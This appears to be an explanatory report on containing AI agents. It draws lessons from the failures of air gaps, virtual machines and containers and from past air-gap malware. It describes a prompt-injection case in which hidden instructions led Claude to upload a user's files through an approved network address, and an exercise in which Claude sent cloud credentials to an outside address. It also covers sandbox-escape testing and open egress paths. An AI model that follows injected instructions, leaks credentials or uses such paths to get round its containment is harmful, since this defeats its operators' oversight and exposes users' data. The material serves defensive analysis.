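# What the history of air-gap and virtual machine escape failures implies for agent containment

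## What isolation boundaries are and what containing an agent asks of them

An isolation boundary is a barrier meant to stop code or data on one side from affecting or reaching the other. Engineers have built such barriers for decades to keep malware away from industrial machinery and to let strangers' programs share a computer. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can run on the same physical computer. A container is a group of processes (running programs) that have a restricted view of the computer and share its operating system kernel with other processes.

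Operators now use the same barriers to contain AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Containing an agent means keeping its effects within a chosen set of systems, whatever the agent tries. Operators usually run an agent's commands inside a sandbox, which is any restricted environment for untrusted code, built from containers, virtual machines or both. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for testing models, the main program handles the agent's request to use a tool, but the shell commands and Python code very often run in a separate, isolated environment, according to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs code from its chat product in a container and built Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, around a full virtual machine, according to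 its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026).

Air gaps, virtual machines and containers have all failed, often in well-documented ways. How much we can learn from those failures about containing agents depends on how the barriers work and on whether that task resembles the jobs engineers designed them for.

### What separates the two sides, and what each barrier trusts

In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one whose failure breaks the protection. The word implies nothing about whether it deserves the trust.

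*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the standard definition of an air gap. The two systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated, so data crosses only by hand. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Because the definition allows such transfers, an air gap relies on the people who carry data across it and on the disks and drives they use. It also relies on somebody's list of what counts as a connection. In 2022 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the issuers of website security certificates, was still discussing whether to add "or wirelessly" to the wording (quoted in Josefowitz's 2022 reply, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*).

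A virtual machine is isolated by software. The hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them apart, sits between each virtual machine (the guest) and the hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2011 *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* describes what a guest sees: a processor, memory, a disk, a network card, a display and a keyboard. Much of this hardware is simulated. The guest's disk, for instance, is typically a file on the physical computer (the host). The guest also runs with reduced privileges. *A Survey of Security Issues in Hardware Virtualization* (Pék, Buttyán and Bencsáth, 2013) explains that when the guest issues an instruction that only a privileged program may carry out, the hypervisor intercepts the instruction, checks it and performs it on the guest's behalf. An attacker who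 has taken over the guest's entire operating system must therefore still get past the hypervisor.

A virtual machine's isolation depends on the hypervisor and on the code that emulates its devices. An emulated network card, for example, is a program on the host's side of the boundary that has to process whatever the guest sends it, including deliberately malformed data. Xen and KVM, two widely used open-source hypervisors, rely heavily on a separate emulator, QEMU, for this work, which is why Pék and colleagues hold that nobody can assess the hypervisors' security separately from QEMU's. NIST calls the hypervisor a single point of security failure because one breach of it puts every guest on the machine at high risk.

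A container has no simulated hardware and no kernel of its own. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and other programs must go through it to get files, memory or a network connection. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) says that a container's image, the package it starts from, should hold only the programs and libraries that the application needs, with the host's kernel supplying the rest. That kernel also keeps containers separate, using features that *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) describes for Linux. Namespaces split the kernel's tables of files, processes, users and network settings into separate copies, so that each container has its own root directory and its own list of processes. Control groups cap how much processor time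 and other hardware a container may use. Capabilities divide the administrator's powers into pieces, so that a process can hold one without the others. In 2017 some resources, including devices, still had no namespace.

A container's isolation therefore depends on the whole shared kernel, which has far more code than most hypervisors. A process that takes over that kernel has taken over the host. For this reason, Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017) advised in *Application Container Security Guide*, a draft for NIST, that containers of different sensitivity should not share a kernel, even though most container software isolates them well. Builders of agent sandboxes often add a second layer for the same reason. In SandboxEscapeBench, its 2026 test of whether agents can break out of containers, AISI puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine. The container in Anthropic's chat product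 uses gVisor, which places a substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the contained code and the real kernel.

### Permitted crossings

A completely sealed system would be easy to defend but hard to use. Byres made this argument about factories and power plants in *Communications of the ACM* in 2013. A plant can create an air gap by unplugging the cable between its control system and the office network, but it still needs updates, such as corrected control logic from a consultant, a software maker's fix for a critical flaw, or a better process recipe from the laboratory. Staff bring these in on USB drives or laptops, a route that is harder to manage than the cable was.

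Byres went further and called the air gap a myth, quoting Sean McGurk, formerly of the US Department of Homeland Security. McGurk said that in hundreds of assessments, the department had never found a company's operations network separate from its business network, and that the two had an average of 11 direct connections. Byres worked for a security vendor, and McGurk's figures cover only the sites the department assessed, so neither shows how rare true air gaps are. Byres conceded that some exist, perhaps in nuclear reactor controls. The argument about updates still applies to reactors, because their software also needs corrections.

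Virtual machines and containers also have built-in ways across their boundaries. NIST observed that guests are often not fully isolated, because full isolation would prevent functions that people need. Many desktop products include "guest tools" that let a guest reach the host's files and clipboard. Administrators need a management system to create, change and delete virtual machines, and whoever controls that system controls all of them. Containers start from images downloaded from a registry, an online store of packaged software, and they keep lasting data in databases or storage outside the container.

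An agent's sandbox usually also has to allow outbound network traffic, or egress. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux tool for confining the code that agents run, lists the usual destinations as the model provider's API, package registries and documentation servers. A coding agent cut off from all three could not install a library or look up how it works, and might not be able to reach its own model.

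Each of these crossings is as much a part of the boundary as the hypervisor, because the boundary is only as strict as its most permissive crossing. In Anthropic's Cowork, the virtual machine's filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic concluded that an approved address is better understood as a "capability grant", because approval covers every function that anyone can reach through that address.

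Monitoring a sandbox from outside also requires access across its boundary. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The reason was that the isolation containing Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic instead lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

### The confinement problem

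The Cowork upload is a recent instance of an old problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. Designers already knew how to stop the service from opening files that the customer had not shared. Lampson asked how to stop the service from sending its owner the data that the customer had shared so that it could do its job.

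Stopping a program from passing on data is harder than restricting what it may open. The system can restrict access by checking each request against a list, but to prevent leaks it has to account for everything the program does that anyone else can observe. Lampson's examples of leaks get steadily harder to deal with. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see to collect payment. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read the pattern in the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Leaks are also hard to notice because they generally leave no evidence, unlike faulty work, which produces wrong answers.

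Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all this, but Lampson dismissed that rule as "quite impractical", since even a request to the supervisor (the role that a kernel or hypervisor plays today) counts as a call. The workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor must then be trusted and must block every channel that runs through it, though Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find all of them in even a moderately complex system. For channels that must stay open, such as the bill, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the channel and the supervisor enforces it, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer willing to accept some leakage can settle for a cap on how much the channel carries.

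A working agent breaks most of these rules at once. A public package registry is neither confined nor trusted in Lampson's sense. Masking requires the customer to specify the program's messages. That is feasible for a bill but nearly impossible for an agent because, as *Sandlock* points out, an agent's behaviour is not known in advance and the safe policy often depends on facts that emerge only while it runs. Even a legitimate query to a documentation server can contain a password. That leaves partial masking, as in Anthropic's repair to Cowork. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's own session token. The operator therefore controls whose account receives the data, but not the rest of the message.

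Lampson's problem concerns only information. Containing an agent is a wider task, because an agent can delete a database without leaking any of it. But according to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, isolation boundaries cannot stop an agent from misusing access it properly holds, because the agent crosses no boundary in doing so (CoSAI, 2026).

### Keeping out and keeping in

The people who put air gaps around control systems were mostly worried about intruders, who have to find a way in, get code running, and then look for passwords or access tokens to go further. An agent's operator has already let it in to run code, and it often holds credentials because its task requires them. CoSAI therefore recommends treating an agent as an insider threat because of its access and abilities, whatever its intent. The label covers an agent that works around a control merely to finish its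 task, as well as one that an outsider has turned by planting instructions in something it reads (prompt injection).

Starting inside a virtual machine gives an agent the access needed to exploit most of the hypervisor flaws in one study. *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues, 2019) sorted the 83 Xen and 20 KVM flaws that the US national database listed for 2016 and 2017 by who could exploit them. Ordinary guest users could exploit 76% of the Xen flaws and 85% of the KVM flaws. Including guest administrators raises the shares to about 96% and 90%. A human attacker has to rent or break into a guest before using these flaws, while an agent in a virtual machine is a guest user from its first command. The figures describe where attacks begin but don't measure how often they escape the guest, and the most common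 effect of these flaws was a crash or stall.

Someone who holds credentials may not need to exploit a flaw at all. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. If Claude had not had access to the credentials, the prompt would have been harmless. Anthropic applies this principle in Cowork by keeping the user's credentials on the host and giving the virtual machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke.

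Containing an agent also requires attention to outgoing traffic, which many networks barely examine. A conventional firewall restricts incoming traffic more tightly than outgoing traffic, but for an agent the outgoing traffic matters at least as much. AISI's 2025 sandboxing protocol gives separate grades for which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the model can reach over the network. A sandbox can protect the host very well and still do a poor job of limiting network access.

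### Escapes and open paths

An escape from a sandbox means crossing an isolation boundary by defeating it, for instance through a flaw in the hypervisor. An open path is a route out that exists because nobody closed it. An agent that takes an open path gets just as far outside the sandbox without defeating anything. Strengthening the boundary can prevent an escape, but it does not close an open path.

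People install gates on purpose, but a gate becomes an open path when it lets through more than its owner intended, and the owner may find out only after something has gone through. This happened in the Cowork upload, where files left even though the hypervisor held and the filter followed its list. CoSAI lists three cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents acted against real systems or people, and reports that in most of them the agent did not escape a sandbox. It used network access that its operators had provided for the task or had left open by mistake. Three cases that an industry group chose to make a point cannot establish a rate, but stronger sandbox walls would not have closed any of those open paths.

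## Design flaws, bugs, misconfigurations and operational drift

Classifying an incident as an escape or an open path identifies the route out of the sandbox, but not why the route existed. A hypervisor may have a hole because a programmer made a mistake or because its designers never considered the attack. A firewall may let traffic out because somebody set it up wrongly, or because somebody opened it for a temporary task and forgot to close it. The cause determines who has to act, since only the software's maker can correct its code for everyone and only the operator can close the firewall.

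### Four classes and a way to sort failures

Design flaws and implementation bugs are built-in faults. A design flaw is a weakness that remains when people build and run the system exactly as specified, and a bug is code that does not follow the design. Misconfigurations and operational drift are operating faults. A misconfiguration is a setting that was wrong from the day the operator set up the system. Operational drift happens when a running system gradually departs from the conditions under which somebody judged it safe.

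Most failures come from misconfiguration, drift, bugs or design flaws. If the operator did not set up and maintain the system as its design requires, the fault is a misconfiguration if it was there from the start, and drift if it developed later. If the operator did everything the design requires, the fault is a bug if the code did not do what the design specifies, and a design flaw if it did.

Suppose a sandbox is designed to let an agent reach only one package registry, and a filter enforces the rule. If the filter's code misreads some addresses and lets them through, that is a bug. If the installer never switched the filter on, that is a misconfiguration. If an engineer allows another address for a week of debugging and nobody removes it, that is operational drift. If the filter works correctly but the registry accepts uploads from anyone, so the agent can publish private data there, that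 is a design flaw. Data can leave in all four cases, and the traffic logs may look similar.

Security engineers have long separated bugs from design flaws. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, brought the two terms into the literature after a workshop in 2003. Peterson (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, noted that programmers can fix a bug where it occurs, while a flaw may need a countermeasure elsewhere in the system. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, give the example of a system that recognises users by their network address. Such a system will confuse users who share an address at different times, even if its code has no bugs. *Insecure Design*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, makes the general point that perfect code cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the control it needed.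 Arce and colleagues also observed that the field had put more effort into finding bugs than flaws, so public lists of known faults probably undercount flaws.

The line between misconfiguration and drift is less standard. NIST's definition, quoted in WatchGuard's *Top 10 Misconfigurations according to CISA*, covers any wrong or less than ideal configuration that could make a system vulnerable, and does not specify when the configuration became wrong. The US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used the word even more broadly in a 2023 advisory. According to Security Today's *NSC, CISA Highlight Top Cyber Misconfigurations* (2023), their examples included both default passwords, which are present from the first day, and poor patch management, which is a failure to keep up afterwards. Published counts of "misconfigurations" therefore mix the two operating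 faults. The timing matters to an operator because a careful inspection on the day of installation can catch every misconfiguration but cannot catch drift, which happens later.

### Where the idea of drift comes from

The theory of drift comes from research on industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Workers discover ways to save effort and managers push for ways to save money. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries, so it tends to migrate toward the limit of safe performance.

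Layers of protection can hide operational drift. When a system has several defences against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. How far one person can safely relax a precaution then depends on what people in other departments have already relaxed. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability, while time pressure and a berth of a different design had changed how the crew docked. Separate departments had made the decisions behind these changes, each trying to keep its own costs down, and none could see their combined effect. Rasmussen concluded that defences in depth are likely to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

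Rasmussen's account explains why margins shrink, but it explains less about why people carry on despite warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined that question in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records instead showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process. Engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. They made repairs, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her book, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, describes how engineers and managers came to share a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

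*System Effects*, which Vaughan wrote after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, describes how the warnings looked at the time. Some were mixed, since a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that the last repair had worked. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, and others came so often that they looked like normal operation. The reviewers who might have objected relied on the project teams for information, so each review tended to confirm the one before.

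*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short paper for doctors, distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as switching off an alarm. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions of designers, builders and managers, and they can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and some local trigger. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, so that an accident is possible only when the holes line up. Latent conditions include more than drift, since a design flaw that nobody has yet exploited is also one. Dormancy is the useful part of the idea for understanding drift, because a system can be well outside its safe conditions for years without any visible sign.

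The theory needs one adjustment for computers. Rasmussen's ferry company and Vaughan's engineers changed what they did or what they would tolerate, but a server can drift even when nobody changes its software or settings. This happens when attackers learn new methods, the vendor releases a patch that nobody installs, or the operator starts storing more valuable data on the server. In each case, the conditions under which somebody judged the server safe no longer hold.

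### The hindsight objection

After an accident, an investigator can trace its origins through years of small decisions, but the people who made those decisions didn't see where they were leading. Engineering Ideas' *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the safety researcher's book, records this as a limit of the concept of drift. Drift is a story that outsiders construct, usually in retrospect, and "from the inside, drift is invisible". Vaughan's evidence supports this, since NASA's damaged seals and lost foam looked like signals of danger only after the accidents.

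A different complaint, made in *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), is that explanations of this kind assume people once worked in an optimal way and then departed from it. If nobody ever worked that way, "drift" only measures the distance between real work and somebody's ideal of it.

The preconditions of an accident can be detectable even when the accident itself is hard to predict. Reason held that the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee, but that people can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong. Vaughan drew a similar lesson from the long run-up to both shuttle accidents, which gave NASA years to intervene. Some remedies aim to make drift easier to see from inside an organization. Code Arcana's *A review of Drift Into Failure* (2016) reports that Dekker suggested moving staff for short periods between sites that do similar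 work, because newcomers can notice small changes that the regular staff no longer see. Rasmussen preferred to identify the limits of safe operation explicitly and make them visible to the people working near them.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model reproduced the predicted drift in a variety of scenarios and pointed to some ways of improving safety. Since the modellers built Rasmussen's pressures into the simulation, the result shows that his account is internally consistent, but it is much weaker evidence that real organisations behave this way. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, treats drift as a large share of the remaining risk in aerospace but concedes that it is hard to predict with models designed to find broken parts.

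Computing has an advantage here over ferries and shuttles. An operator can record the conditions under which it judged a sandbox safe: the software versions, the permitted addresses, the credentials inside, and the kind of model it is meant to hold. Anyone can later compare the running system with that record and find differences without waiting for an accident. The record also answers most of the complaint about ideals, because the operator actually approved the standard. But it does not show which differences will matter. If nobody recorded the conditions, the hindsight objection still applies, because an investigator has to reconstruct the operator's assumptions after a breach.

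### Four hard cases

Many products ship with **insecure defaults**, settings that make the product easy to try but are unsafe if left unchanged. CIRCL's catalogue entry *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* describes a default that the maker intends the installer or administrator to change, and links 404 recorded vulnerabilities to this weakness. If an administrator skips that step, the failure counts as a misconfiguration under the sorting test, because the design required the change. If the maker never told anyone to change the setting, the failure is a design flaw, because the administrator did what the design required.

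The CVE Program, which runs the main public list of software vulnerabilities, makes a similar distinction. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that the organisations that assign entries should treat a default as a vulnerability in the product if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour or allows direct exploitation. They may exempt a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. The program acknowledges that these decisions take judgement and are more open to dispute than most.

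A failure can be both a design flaw and a misconfiguration when two designs are involved, the product's and the operator's. A container product that allows network access by default and explains this badly has a design flaw. An operator who planned a sealed sandbox, but used this product without checking its network access, has also misconfigured the sandbox. NSA and CISA (2023) divide the responsibility in much this way, telling network defenders to remove default credentials and manufacturers to stop shipping products that need so much correction. Analysts therefore need to specify which system they are judging before they apply the test.

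Some failures come from careless use of a documented feature, such as folders that a guest shares with its host. The CVE Program advises against calling it a product vulnerability when an authorised user makes a well-documented change to a default. Any fault lies in the deployment. If an operator shares a folder of passwords on the first day, against its own rules, that is a misconfiguration. If someone shares the folder later for a quick repair and leaves it shared, that is drift. If the operator's plan called for sharing the folder, the plan has a design flaw.

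NIST's *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012) put such cases in their own category, "software feature misuse", separate from software flaws and configuration issues. LeMay, Scarfone and Mell argued that every useful feature depends on assumptions about whom or what to trust, and that someone can violate those assumptions. They admitted that misuse is hard to distinguish from the other two categories. The four classes used here don't list misuse separately, but identifying the trust assumption helps to find the fault. In the Cowork upload, the filter's design relied on the assumption that traffic to Anthropic's own service would go to the user's own account. The filter worked as specified but the assumption was false, so the case is a design flaw.

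A known bug that remains unpatched is still a bug. But once the maker has released a patch and the operator has had a fair chance to install it, a system without the patch is no longer maintained as its design requires, and drift better explains a breach. One example is the outdated component behind Azurescape, a break-out that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's container service. If the operator installed a version that was already outdated on the first day, the fault is a misconfiguration instead. No general rule fixes how long a fair chance lasts. The operator's own patching deadline is the natural standard, and without one, careful people could disagree by several weeks about when the bug became drift.

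**A risk that somebody accepted years ago and nobody has reviewed** can reasonably be called a design flaw, because the weakness was in the specification from the beginning, the code works as intended, and nobody has changed a setting or missed a patch. LeMay and colleagues discuss the Address Resolution Protocol, which computers on a local network use to match IP addresses to hardware addresses. It accepts every reply without verification, so an attacker on the network can send false ones and redirect or block traffic. They trace weaknesses of this sort to the design stage, including those where a designer knew of the problem and relied on another control to compensate. Reviewing the risk would not by itself remove the weakness, though a redesign might.

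The argument for drift is that accepting a risk is a judgement about particular conditions, such as what the system holds, who might attack it and what else protects it. When those conditions change, the judgement no longer covers the running system. LeMay and colleagues also provide evidence for this side, since the protocol was more than 25 years old when they wrote and they thought its original assumptions were unlikely to still be reasonable. Columbia offers a parallel from outside computing. Foam that came off the fuel tank violated the shuttle's design requirements, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that this may have happened on every mission. The board also found that managers nevertheless came to treat it as a maintenance matter. The parallel is imperfect because NASA's acceptance grew flight by flight, while an operator may accept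 a risk in a single meeting.

From here on, "drift" also covers accepted risks that nobody has reviewed. It is a more useful label for them than "design flaw" because the operator could have reviewed the risk and then added a control, withdrawn the system or accepted the risk again with current information. "Design flaw" suggests that only the designers could have prevented the breach. "Maintain" in the sorting test therefore includes reviewing accepted risks as well as installing patches, and AISI's unreviewed decision to allow internet access during its tests counts as drift.

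This use of "drift" applies only to risks that somebody knew about and accepted. Otherwise, every old design flaw would count as drift because somebody could have looked for it. A flaw that nobody had noticed remains a design flaw, however old it is. So does a risk that was unreasonable to accept given what people knew at the time, because conditions were never safe to begin with.

### One bug over 75 months

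The explanation of a breach can change while the code stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a maker ships a hypervisor with a bug in month 0. A researcher discloses the bug in month 60, and the maker releases a patch in month 61. The operator has a policy of installing security patches within 30 days but updates all its hosts except one, which still has the bug in month 75.

| Date of the breach | State of the bug | Class that explains the breach |
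|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | On every host, not publicly known | Bug |
| Month 60 | Publicly known, no patch yet | Bug |
| Month 61 | Patch just released, deadline still ahead | Bug |
| Month 75 | On one host, 14 months after the patch | Drift |

In month 30 the operator has done everything the design requires, but the code does not do what the design says. If the product's maker also does not know of the bug when the attacker first uses it, the bug is a zero-day. Disclosure in month 60 makes an attack more likely, but the operator still has no patch to install. The label could change then if the maker also published a temporary workaround, such as switching off an emulated device, and the operator ignored it. In month 61 the operator is still within its deadline.

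By month 75, the bug alone no longer explains much about the breach. The maker shipped the same bug to every host, but the attacker got through only on the one that had missed the patch because of operational drift.

If the operator had instead built the vulnerable host in month 70 from an old installation file, the fault would be a misconfiguration, because the host would have been outdated from its first day. A scan in month 75 would show only an outdated hypervisor in either case. An investigator needs the host's history to choose between the labels, and operators do not always keep one.

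### Why most incidents need several labels

The breach in month 75 probably involved more than a missing patch. Perhaps the attacker reached the host through a firewall rule that had been wrong since the first day, then moved to other machines because the system's design gave every host the same password. Arce and colleagues warn against sharing one secret across all of a system's client machines. The incident would then involve a bug, drift, a misconfiguration and a design flaw. Correcting any of the first three would have stopped the attack, and correcting the design would have confined it to one host.

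Such mixtures are normal. Reason wrote that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions, and the more layers of defence a system has, the more of them must fail before anyone is harmed. The labels therefore apply to faults, and an incident can have as many labels as it has faults. Counts of incidents by class should add up to more than the number of incidents. A statistic that gives each incident one label depends on someone's choice of which fault to name.

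That choice makes "root cause" a risky phrase. Rasmussen argued that when normal work has prepared the ground for an accident, removing the act that triggered it would very likely only have left something else to trigger it another day. Investigators also tend to find the sort of cause their method looks for. A team that searches for vulnerable code will find a bug, even if interviews with the administrators would have turned up a missed patch. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the same point about medicine, where the accident model behind a technique directly shapes the analysis and then its results.

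NASA's experience shows what can happen when an investigation defines the cause of a failure too narrowly. The commission that investigated Challenger named "flawed decision making" as the primary human cause. NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. It also rewrote its procedures and began to track anomalies systematically. But the safety offices at its centres were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee, outside budget pressure continued, and some of the improvements did not last. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in what Vaughan describes as a strikingly similar way. The Columbia board's report, in the text that Spaceflight Now published, gives the organisational causes as much weight as the physical one. Two accidents at one agency cannot prove a general law, and Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the second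 investigation, was assessing her own theory. Still, the loss of Columbia is hard to explain if replacing the people who made the Challenger decision had been enough to fix the problem.

Operators should still fix the obvious fault while they look for deeper ones. Ale (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, asks why organisations that leave obvious causes in place would act on the more intricate scenarios that sophisticated models produce. In the invented example, the operator should patch the last host the same day. It can then find out why nobody had noticed the host for 14 months, since other hosts may have been missed for the same reason.

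## How air-gapped networks have been breached

An air gap contains no code, so it cannot have an implementation bug. Malware gets across through something people carry or connect, and any bug it exploits is in a computer on the isolated side. In most known cases, people carried a USB drive across the gap. In others, a network its owners thought was protected had a connection they did not know about.

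### agent.btz on US military networks

The US Defense Department keeps classified data on separate networks so that an intruder on its ordinary networks cannot reach it. In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread on both kinds of network. William Lynn, deputy defense secretary when the Pentagon disclosed the breach in 2010, said that before the breach "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education.

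The agent.btz worm reached the classified network on a thumb drive that somebody in the Middle East used to move data from the unclassified one. Threatpost reported that the infection began when somebody plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base there, and that the worm then reached a network under US Central Command. The worm also reached the top-secret network, according to emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, a commentary on a Washington Post article.

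The drives seem to have been ordinary ones. In October 2026, *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) traced the infection to flash drives from a nearby kiosk. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026) excerpts a story The Register ran the same month about US pilots who planned missions in Afghanistan with infected drives. Both accounts appeared 18 years after the infection. There may also have been more than one point of entry.

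According to Threatpost, agent.btz was reportedly a variant of an older and better-known worm that copied itself whenever someone plugged in an infected drive. It relied on AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program from a newly inserted drive. AutoRun worked as Microsoft had designed it, so under the sorting test the fault in Windows was a design flaw. The department's fault was probably a design flaw too. Its response included a complete ban on removable storage, which suggests that the rules had previously let people carry drives to the classified side. If the rules already forbade this and people did it anyway, the fault was operational drift.

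It is less certain how much harm the worm did. Lynn wrote in Foreign Affairs that it had created a "digital beachhead, from which data could be transferred" to servers under foreign control, according to the Associated Press (2010). Threatpost retold this as an actual transfer of data, which Lynn's words do not support. People also disagree about who was responsible. An article on the website of Brookings, a US think tank, reported that insiders doubted it was a foreign spy attack. Lynn answered that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the forensic evidence. *Jumping the air gap*, a comparison of air-gap malware by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), notes an attribution to the espionage group Turla that some experts do not accept. The dispute bears on how well air gaps work, because if the worm reached a classified network by accident, that would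 show that malware can cross an air gap without any effort by an attacker to get it across.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, a case that The Cipher Brief dates to 2010. Operators isolate the control systems of such plants so that outsiders cannot send commands to the machinery. Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security testified at a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (*Cybersecurity*, 2011) that Stuxnet had raised the threat because of what attackers left behind in networks, rather than what they took.

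The Stuxnet worm entered an air-gapped network on a USB drive. It exploited a bug in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that point to other files. Someone had to plug in the drive, but the bug then let malicious code on it run without any further action by the user. ESET calls this the most famous flaw of its kind. Byres argued that control systems in general need files from outside, and that a plant that brings them in on USB drives is trusting every drive it accepts.

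Sabotaging an air-gapped network also takes less communication across the gap than spying on it. A spy has to get data out, but code that carries its own instructions can do damage without sending anything back.

### Seventeen frameworks in fifteen years

ESET's comparison covers 17 frameworks, or sets of malicious programs that work together, some of them 15 years apart. The company found no precise technical definition of air-gap malware, so it defined the term as malware with a covert, offline way to communicate between an isolated system and the attacker, either in both directions or only outward.

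ESET classes most of the frameworks as "connected". The attacker first infects a computer that has internet access, often through an email attachment or a link, and malware there infects any USB drive that somebody plugs in. The drive's owner then carries it to the air-gapped network. The rarer "offline" frameworks involve no internet-connected computer, and all the signs suggest that an operator or collaborator on site prepares the drive. Militaries still worry about insiders. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (November 2026) discussed the danger they pose to India's air-gapped defence networks, after a warning from the country's air force chief.

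Every framework attacked Windows and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than 75% of them (at least 13) used malicious shortcuts or AutoRun files to get into the first isolated computer or to spread from there. ESET found no confirmed attack that sent data through emissions such as sound or radio waves, which researchers have demonstrated in laboratories.

About half of the frameworks could only send data outward. Their operators could not update the malware or give it new orders once it was inside, so it carried out fixed tasks, usually surveying the system and stealing files. Outbound transfer is more relevant to agent containment than inbound transfer because an agent in an isolated test environment is already inside, and the drives that staff take out of the room could carry its data.

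The study counts tools rather than breaches, and ESET knew of three of the 17 only from leaked documents, having never found a sample in use. The finding about Windows may also partly reflect where security companies look, since the study could include a framework for another operating system only if somebody had discovered it.

### Cases reported since 2024

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes the group's attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected its tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. The group also repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

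The embassy attack depended on a user who carried one USB drive back and forth between a connected computer and an isolated one. On the isolated computer, the user had to open a program disguised as a folder. After that, the drive carried information out and new programs in as the user moved it between the computers as usual, with no further mistake needed.

This attack needed a drive that was carried to and from the isolated computer without an effective inspection, but it did not need a software bug on that computer. The lapse was a design flaw if the embassy's procedures allowed it, or an operational failure if they required a check that nobody carried out.

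Part of this account is inferred. ESET never learned how GoldenJackal got into the connected computer, and it did not observe the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. For the European government body, ESET says only that the tools were capable of targeting air-gapped systems, which is weaker evidence than an observed crossing.

In June 2026, Japan's army disclosed a breach of the closed network where it keeps classified information. The army brings outside data into this network on USB drives when necessary. Newsweek, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that infected drives were used on the network from March 2024 until February 2025. According to an excerpt reposted in *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (BenLurkin, 2026), six of eight drives carried the same malware, which other researchers had linked to a Chinese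 hacker group. More than 50 computers had been connected to the drives, and nearly half of those handled classified data such as unit movements.

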